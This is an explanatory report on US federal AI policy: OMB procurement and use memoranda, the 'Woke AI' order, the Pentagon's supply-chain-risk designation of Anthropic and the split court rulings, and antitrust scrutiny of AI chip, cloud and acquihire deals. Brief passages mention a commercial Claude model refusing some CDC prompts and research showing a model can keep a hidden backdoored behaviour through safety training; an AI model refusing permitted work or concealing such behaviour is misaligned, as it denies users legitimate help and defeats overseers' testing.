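The government can put pressure on AI developers that want to sell to federal agencies, much as the DNA screening policy binds laboratories that want federal money. A president has little power to tell a developer how to build a model, but agencies decide what they buy and on what terms. Those terms now cover testing, political bias and military use. In 2026, a dispute over one such term led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a security risk, and two courts have disagreed about whether the label was legal.

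A seller may apply the government's terms to its whole product, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive. Terms that affect training or documentation are more likely to reach other customers than usage rules, which a company can easily change from one contract to the next. For example, Anthropic sells national security agencies a special family of models, Claude Gov, under looser usage rules than those for its commercial models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix.

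### The OMB memoranda

The White House budget office, OMB, has set most of the general terms in memoranda to other agencies.

| Memorandum | Date | Subject | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | How agencies use AI | Replaced by M-25-21 |
| M-24-18 | September 2024 | How agencies buy AI | Replaced by M-25-22 |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | How agencies use AI | Keeps most of M-24-10's safeguards |
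| M-25-22 | April 2025 | How agencies buy AI | Companion to M-25-21 |
| M-26-04 | December 2025 | Political neutrality of language models | Carries out Executive Order 14319 |

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under Biden, required extra safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Under Trump, OMB merged the earlier risk levels into a single category, "high-impact AI" (ML Strategies, 2025). It dropped the duties to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and to let them opt out and have a human decide instead. Most of the other safeguards survived, which is surprising given how sharply Trump had criticised Biden's approach. One reason is that a 2020 statute requires OMB to give agencies such guidance.

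Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes M-25-22, the memorandum that covers purchasing. Agencies should favour American products and avoid depending on a single vendor. A vendor may not train its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. Neither M-25-22 nor the other April memorandum covers national security systems.

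### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety, under the definition that Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, gave agencies as OMB's director. Examples include decisions about housing, credit, jobs and medical care. Having a human approve the result does not automatically take a system out of the category. Before and during such a use, an agency must:

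1. test the AI under conditions like those it will meet in practice;
2. write an impact assessment;
3. monitor the AI for harm and declining performance;
4. train the staff who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. take feedback from users and the public.

### A model that flags fraud

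Suppose an agency that pays housing benefits wants to buy a model that flags claims likely to be fraudulent. OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact if the agency relies mainly on the model's output. If investigators will treat a flag as one clue among many, an official can state in writing that the use is not high-impact. The agency's Chief AI Officer can overrule that official, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision.

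Testing matters here because fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 90% of those but also 5% of honest claims. It will flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones. If an agency cut off benefits at every flag, about 85% of the people who lost them would have done nothing wrong. Something similar happened in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, when an automated system accused unemployed people of fraud. The state later reviewed cases that no human had checked and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

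If the vendor refuses to show the agency its code or training data, the agency can send the model sample claims and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency's impact assessment must set out the expected benefit, the quality of the data, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency could also begin with a small pilot, which is exempt from the seven practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it.

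Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year, and publish a summary.

If the system does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it. But OMB is the only body outside the agency that enforces the memorandum, which creates no rights for the public. A tenant who wrongly lost benefits could not sue under it and would have to rely on the benefits statute or the constitutional right to due process.

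### What the inventories show

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the seven practices. Their published inventories are the main public evidence of whether they do, and that evidence is mixed. In December 2024, under Biden's rules, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and identified 227 that could affect rights or safety. They obtained extra time to meet the requirements for most of those 227.

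A more troubling case is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people by their faces. In the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, ICE listed the app as both high-impact and already in use, but it had not finished the impact assessment. OMB had told agencies to finish the assessment before deploying a high-impact system, and ICE agents were already scanning faces on the street. ICE could reply that the year OMB allowed for documenting the practices had not yet run out.

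Outsiders can use an agency's inventory to see whether it claims to have tested a system, but they can seldom learn how well the system performed. The inventories are therefore more useful for finding missing paperwork than for finding bad models. They also leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where mistakes could be most serious.

### Ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the large language models that agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

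OMB put the order into practice with M-26-04. Agencies must write the two conditions into new contracts for language models and, where feasible, into existing ones. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, basic documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

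The administration argues that taxpayers should not pay for models that distort facts for political reasons. Trump cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. That was a real failure, and a government office could not rely on such a tool. The second condition is the weak point, because people disagree about what is neutral. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gave no example from the right, so a cautious vendor might conclude that leaning right is safer than leaning left.

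The rule is milder than the order's title suggests, since a vendor can largely comply by disclosing how it instructs and tests its model. Developers can also measure some kinds of bias, for example by asking a model for the best case for each side of a political question and comparing the quality of the two answers. Anthropic published a test like this in November 2025 and applied it to its ordinary commercial models. The order can explain little of this work on commercial products, because the company had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

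### Any lawful use

Contracts also set what the government may do with a model after buying it. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A vendor that signs such a contract cannot forbid a use that the law allows. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause for its contracts.

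National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, also requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within the law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agencies must meet these requirements, so they will apply them to suppliers through contract terms and tests. The requirements suit a buyer that wants no vendor interference, but they also give officials a reason to reject a model that is not yet dependable enough for combat.

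### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for them allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but the company had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

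That autumn, while negotiating to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It did not think Claude could yet be trusted to fight without human control. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can often legally buy location records from data brokers, and a model could turn them into profiles of millions of people.

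Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the limits would have had little effect on the Pentagon in the near future, and the two sides were really arguing about who gets to set them.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while forcing the company to provide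 it implies that the government needs it. The government never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for internal work such as payroll.

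OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It agreed to allow all lawful uses but said the contract and its technical safeguards ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater".

### One company, two designations

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The statutes have different definitions, and challenges under them go to different courts.

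| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

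Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, a panel refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, because it judged that the military's choice of technology during an armed conflict outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The two rulings left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

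### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

The government argued that Anthropic's refusal, rather than its public statements, had created the risk. Lin did not believe this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. Officials had also put their motives in writing. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in the four-page memorandum that was the main justification for the designation.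 The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model after delivering it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

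Lin also held that Hegseth had misused § 3252, which covers sabotage by adversaries and lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems. It does not let him control contractors' unrelated business. Hegseth had not shown that he considered milder measures, as the statute requires, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

In a ruling that matters for future presidents, Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump lacked any constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using a product. She objected that he had done so to punish speech. The final order therefore blocks the measures but lets the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

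### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Washington judges applied a broader statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He concluded that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, and that Hegseth had violated neither the act nor the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", the Yale blog Notice & Comment reported.

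The courts split partly because the statutes differ. The 2018 act doesn't require a supplier to be an adversary, so the Pentagon had less to prove under it. But both courts also considered the constitutional claims, and they disagreed on those too.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a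 rehearing more likely than usual.

The designation under the 2018 act stands for now. Even after the government lost in California, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the Pentagon's own systems, but the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic remains blocked. In June, before either court's final ruling, Rozenshtein called the designation "legally dubious" but thought the export-control letter, which rests on a separate law, had at least a plausible legal basis.

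### Who should decide what is lawful?

The government argues that elected officials and the laws of Congress, not a company's terms of service, should determine how the military fights. A commander cannot plan around a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that government lawyers warned in court that Anthropic might withdraw its technology over its "ideological" views. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) adds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

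This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, and Anthropic accepted it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker argument for trying to cut Anthropic off from customers who have nothing to do with the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, a loss few suppliers could afford for stating a safety limit in public.

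The concern that a developer might tamper with its model is more reasonable than the way officials acted on it. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training, so the Pentagon's tests might miss one. But any developer could plant such a behaviour, including those that accept every lawful use of their models. Inspecting all suppliers more closely would reduce the danger more than banning the one that argued in public. The National Security Agency had also reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos by mid-April, which suggests that the government was not very worried.

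"Any lawful use" also protects less than it seems to, because the government interprets the law first and often in secret. No statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Anthropic's contract limits would have stayed in force after such a change, which is why the company wanted them and the Pentagon objected. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on both uses into law for every supplier.

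## What has the executive branch done about control of chips, cloud computing and data?

Anthropic can manage without the Pentagon as a customer but not without computing power, much of which it gets from Amazon and Google. Both companies also own shares in Anthropic and sell AI models that compete with its own. OpenAI had a similar relationship with Microsoft as it grew. Biden told agencies to address this kind of dependence, and the FTC spent a year studying it. Under Trump, the FTC and the Justice Department have kept several inquiries open, but as of early December 2026 neither appears to have gone to court over an AI partnership or hiring deal.

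### A few suppliers with several roles

The key inputs for AI are chips, cloud computing, data and skilled staff. Most analysts put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% or more in 2025. Its hold is strongest on chips for training models. *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal* describes more competition in chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

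Cloud computing is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Many smaller companies shared the rest.

Nobody publishes market shares for data, because companies seldom sell their best collections. Google has search queries and YouTube, and Meta has the posts on Facebook and Instagram. These private collections matter more now that developers have already used much of the public internet.

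American antitrust law allows a company to be large, but it forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition and getting or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. In AI, the worry is about suppliers that play several roles at once. A cloud company may rent chips to a start-up whose model competes with its own. In a shortage, it can serve itself and its favoured partner first. It can also see how much computing the start-up is buying, and so guess when a new model is coming.

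### From Biden's competition order to Trump's action plan

Biden set his competition policy before the AI boom. The White House's *Executive Order 14036* (2021) warned that excessive market concentration "threatens basic economic liberties". According to the American Hospital Association's *White House revokes executive order on competition from previous administration* (2025), the order included 72 initiatives for more than a dozen agencies and set up a White House Competition Council to coordinate them. Biden could instruct the departments, but he only "encouraged" the FTC to act, because the law then protected its independence.

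The order's most durable result for AI is a set of merger guidelines. Biden had encouraged the FTC and the Justice Department to revise the old ones, and they published the new ones in December 2023 (Quillian and Nabili, 2025, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*). The FTC also banned most non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. The ban would have helped start-ups hire AI engineers outside California, where such agreements are already void. A federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide, according to Foley's *Takeaways From President Trump's Revocation of Biden-Era Executive Order on Competition*.

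In section 5.3 of Executive Order 14110, Biden applied the same policy to AI. He told agencies to address concentrated control of key inputs, stop unlawful collusion and keep dominant firms from disadvantaging their competitors. He gave the commerce secretary more specific tasks, such as creating flexible membership terms to help smaller companies join the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a chip research body (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The AI Executive Order and Antitrust Enforcement* (2023)). Again he only encouraged the FTC to consider using its powers. The FTC opened its study of AI partnerships less than three months after the order.

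Trump revoked the AI order, including Section 5.3, in January 2025 and the competition order on 13 August that year. The White House's *Revocation of Executive Order on Competition* has one substantive sentence and leaves agencies' statutory powers unchanged. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in an FTC statement that Biden's competition order had "encouraged top-down competition regulations" and added to undue hostility toward mergers. The advocacy group Public Knowledge complained in *A Setback for Digital Fairness* that Trump had removed a framework that let agencies act together.

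Both sides probably overstated its importance. The antitrust statutes had not changed, and Ferguson had already decided in February 2025 to keep the 2023 merger guidelines. He wanted stability between administrations, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. The main loss was the council, which could press a slow agency to finish its work.

Trump's competition policy mostly targets government rules. In April 2025 he gave agencies 70 days to list regulations that help create monopolies or put up unnecessary barriers to entry (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025)).

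The AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes a similar approach to computing. It says that buying large amounts of computing power often requires a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. It proposes a financial market for computing, like those for oil or grain. A start-up that needed 1,000 chips for three weeks could then buy the time at the day's price, or fix a price months ahead. Such a market would make it easier to rent idle chips, but it would not produce more chips or give buyers an alternative to Nvidia. The plan also supports the National AI Research Resource, a programme begun under Biden that gives researchers access to computing and data.

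The plan also called for a review of past FTC orders and of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure the investigations did not rest on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 consumer protection order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The largest competition inquiry from Biden's time, into Microsoft, continued.

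### What the FTC learned about the partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the commission sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), three days before Biden left office. The sums below come from public reports that the staff collected.

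| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before counting Amazon's last $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| What the investor got | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |

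FTC staff called the second row "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $4 billion on the company's cloud. If providing a dollar's worth of computing costs the company 60 cents, its net cost is $2.4 billion, and it receives $4 billion worth of shares. It can also report $4 billion in cloud sales. If the developer fails, the company still has the data centres, and one provider noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

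One of the investors had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately. But the staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership.

The investors also got rights that an ordinary shareholder would not have. These varied from deal to deal, and the published report often hides which company had which:

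- **A say in decisions.** At least one investor had a right to be consulted. Microsoft had a seat as an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.
- **Equal or exclusive access.** At least one developer could not release a new model itself before its partner's cloud had it.
- **Technology.** Several investors had access to their partner's intellectual property, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.
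- **Business information.** Investors saw figures such as revenue and customer numbers. One thought its partner's plans gave it a "crystal ball" for future demand.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The developers received discounted computing, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use.

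The staff named three risks. A cloud company might favour its partner and leave other developers short of computing power or talent. The partner might find it too expensive to switch clouds, because of its spending commitments and the work of adapting its software. And the cloud company might use what it learned about its partner's business to build competing products.

The evidence was strongest on shortages. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Any fast-growing industry can face shortages, and the document does not show that the company was holding chips back to hurt its partner's rivals. The staff did not question other developers or define a market, and they reached no view on whether anyone had broken the law. FTC chair Lina Khan went somewhat further in the agency's press release, saying such partnerships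 can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in part and stressed what AI could do for innovation and growth (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Some of the terms are already out of date because OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts and took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which promised to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. So the developers have more suppliers to choose from than when the FTC began its study, but circular spending is much larger.

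### The merger test, with numbers

The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with 100 equal sellers scores 100.

Suppose three large companies rent out AI chips. Alder has 30% of the market, Birch 25% and Cedar 15%, and ten small companies have 3% each:

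30² + 25² + 15² + (10 × 3²) = 900 + 625 + 225 + 90 = 1,840

Birch now buys one of the small companies, which brings its share to 28%:

30² + 28² + 15² + (9 × 3²) = 900 + 784 + 225 + 81 = 1,990

The index rises by 150, which is twice the product of the merging companies' market shares (2 × 25 × 3). Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Birch's purchase exceeds both limits. Birch could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new companies can easily enter the market. If Cedar had bought the same company, the index would have risen by only 90, too little to trigger the presumption. Birch would not have faced the presumption under the 2010 guidelines, which set the limits at 2,500 and 200.

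The result depends heavily on how the agencies define the market. By Synergy's figures, the three big cloud companies contribute 1,410 points and the many small ones add little, so worldwide cloud computing probably falls short of 1,800. Nvidia's 80% share of AI chips contributes 6,400 points by itself. If Nvidia bought a rival with just 1% of that market, the index would rise by 160.

Now suppose that instead of buying a competitor, Birch pays $2 billion for a non-voting 10% stake in an AI model developer, and the developer promises to spend $2 billion on Birch's chips. The index does not change, because the two companies sell different things. Even if Birch had its own model, the standard calculation would not fit well, since it treats the merging companies as one and a 10% holder without votes does not control the developer. Birch would probably not have to notify anyone beforehand either,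 because the notification rules cover voting shares but generally not non-voting ones, and a contract for cloud services is not an acquisition.

The Clayton Act, the main merger statute, still covers such a deal because it applies to the purchase of "any part" of a company's stock. Under Guideline 11, which The Fashion Law's *Merger Guidelines* summarises, the agencies review a minority stake by asking whether the investor can influence the other company, whether it now has less reason to compete with it, and whether it gets sensitive information. These concerns match what FTC staff found in the partnerships quite closely. But no numerical threshold triggers a presumption of harm, so the government would have to prove harm with documents and testimony.

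An FTC challenge can succeed when one company tries to buy another outright. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. The companies abandoned the deal two months later.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

Companies must normally notify the government before closing a merger worth more than $133.9 million, and then wait while officials review it. Some large technology companies avoid this by hiring a start-up's founders and best engineers and taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which leaves the start-up in existence with few of its former staff. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that many of these "reverse acquihires" need no filing because neither a job offer nor a non-exclusive licence normally counts as buying shares or assets.

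In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the staff Microsoft had hired. About 66% of the employees of another start-up, Adept, went to Amazon that June, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*.

The largest such deal is Nvidia's with Groq, a designer of inference chips, in December 2025. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Goodwin puts the price at $20 billion, and Méndez, reporting for Reuters, at $17 billion. Groq was a small competitor in the part of the market where Nvidia is weakest, and it advertised chips up to ten times as energy-efficient as the type Nvidia makes. Nvidia replied to critics that it had not acquired Groq, which remains an independent business (Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia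 Groq Deal, Should You Be Worried*). That is formally true, but the price suggests that Nvidia was paying mostly for the people, since few investors would pay $17 billion for a licence that others can also buy.

In January 2026, Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to check that acquihires were not "an attempt to get around" merger review (Bloomberg Government, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). By March, the commission's top antitrust official thought they appeared designed solely to avoid merger filings (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called them a "red flag" (Torys, *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector*, 2026).

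The New York Times reported in September that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it, and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to file is about $53,000 a day, or roughly $14 million after nine months, which is less than a tenth of 1% of the lower reported price. A company could treat such a fine as a minor cost of hiring a rival's best people.

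The agencies also have a stronger option, which is to challenge a deal that nobody had to file (Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*). They would have to convince a judge that a licence and a group of job offers together amount to an acquisition of assets, a question no court has settled. The Groq deal would be worth testing in court because Nvidia's market share makes the harm easier to argue than it would be for most buyers. A remedy is harder to imagine. A court can hardly order engineers back to their old employer, though it could cancel the licence or make Nvidia drop any restrictions on what the engineers do next.

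### Where the inquiries stand

| Inquiry or case | Agency | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI | FTC | Still open at the last report, in mid-2026; no lawsuit has become public |
| Nvidia's conduct toward chip buyers | Justice Department | Reported in 2024; no public outcome |
| Nvidia's deal with Groq | Justice Department | Open when reported in September 2026 |
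| Google's monopoly in search | Justice Department | The government won, and both sides have appealed |

The Microsoft inquiry is the broadest. It began in the last months of Biden's presidency and continued under Ferguson. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the questions concerned how Microsoft licenses its software. Competitors complain that Microsoft bundles its products and makes its programs more expensive or awkward to run on another company's cloud. In early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors to examine whether Microsoft illegally monopolises business computing with its cloud software and AI products, including its assistant Copilot (Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026)). Agencies normally question rivals before filing a lawsuit, but they also do so in cases they later drop.

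Much less is known about the wider Nvidia inquiry. King and Nylen (2024), in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount*, reported that the Justice Department had moved from questionnaires to subpoenas. Officials were reportedly concerned that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its competitors. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*. There has been no public news of the inquiry for two years, which suggests that it has stalled or moved slowly, though the department does not have to announce when it closes an inquiry.

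On data, the government has gone further in court. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified rivals and barred it from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini AI app. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the government has appealed that refusal. Under Biden, the Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Trump's officials dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of future investments, because a forced sale might have unintended effects on AI. That concern was reasonable, since Anthropic would have lost a major backer over conduct it had no part in.

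The FTC is also reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

### Mergers in 2026

Goodwin found that large AI and technology deals securing inputs, infrastructure, distribution or data had drawn limited review and no enforcement. In December 2025, American officials cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel, another chipmaker. The following February, the Justice Department let the photo libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock merge without conditions, although their pictures can also be used to train AI. According to Goodwin, officials saw AI image generators as a growing source of competition. Britain's regulator reviewed the same merger and required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business.

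The government also has less information than it expected. On 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the expanded notification form that merging companies had used for a year. The form had asked them to describe their supply relationships, which are the source of much of the concern about AI. Companies now use the older, shorter form while the agencies consider writing a replacement.

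Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, announced her departure on the same day. She had been in office for less than a year, and there were reports of friction with the rest of the administration. Goodwin advises companies with politically prominent deals to expect that people outside the agencies may influence the result.

Officials have been more welcoming of cooperation between companies. In February the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations among competitors, to replace guidelines that Biden's officials had withdrawn. Assefi said that collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged". Clear guidance would help the signatories of the September accord when they meet to set safety standards, including by helping them recognize when a discussion of standards becomes one of prices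 or release dates.

### Can the president direct the FTC?

When Biden wrote his orders, he could only encourage the FTC, because Congress had let presidents remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

Trump challenged this arrangement. In Executive Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, he told independent agencies to submit their important draft rules to the White House, consult it on their priorities and follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. The order also gave OMB a role in their spending. A month later he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" (NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent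 Agencies*).

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the limit on removing FTC commissioners is unconstitutional and overruling the 1935 decision (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)). The same day, the Court did not let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor, so some agencies may keep more protection than others.

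The president can now enforce an instruction to the FTC by dismissing any commissioner who refuses to follow it. If Trump told the FTC to drop its Microsoft inquiry, probably nobody could make the agency continue. State attorneys general and Microsoft's competitors could still bring their own antitrust suits, but they might lack the documents the FTC has gathered.

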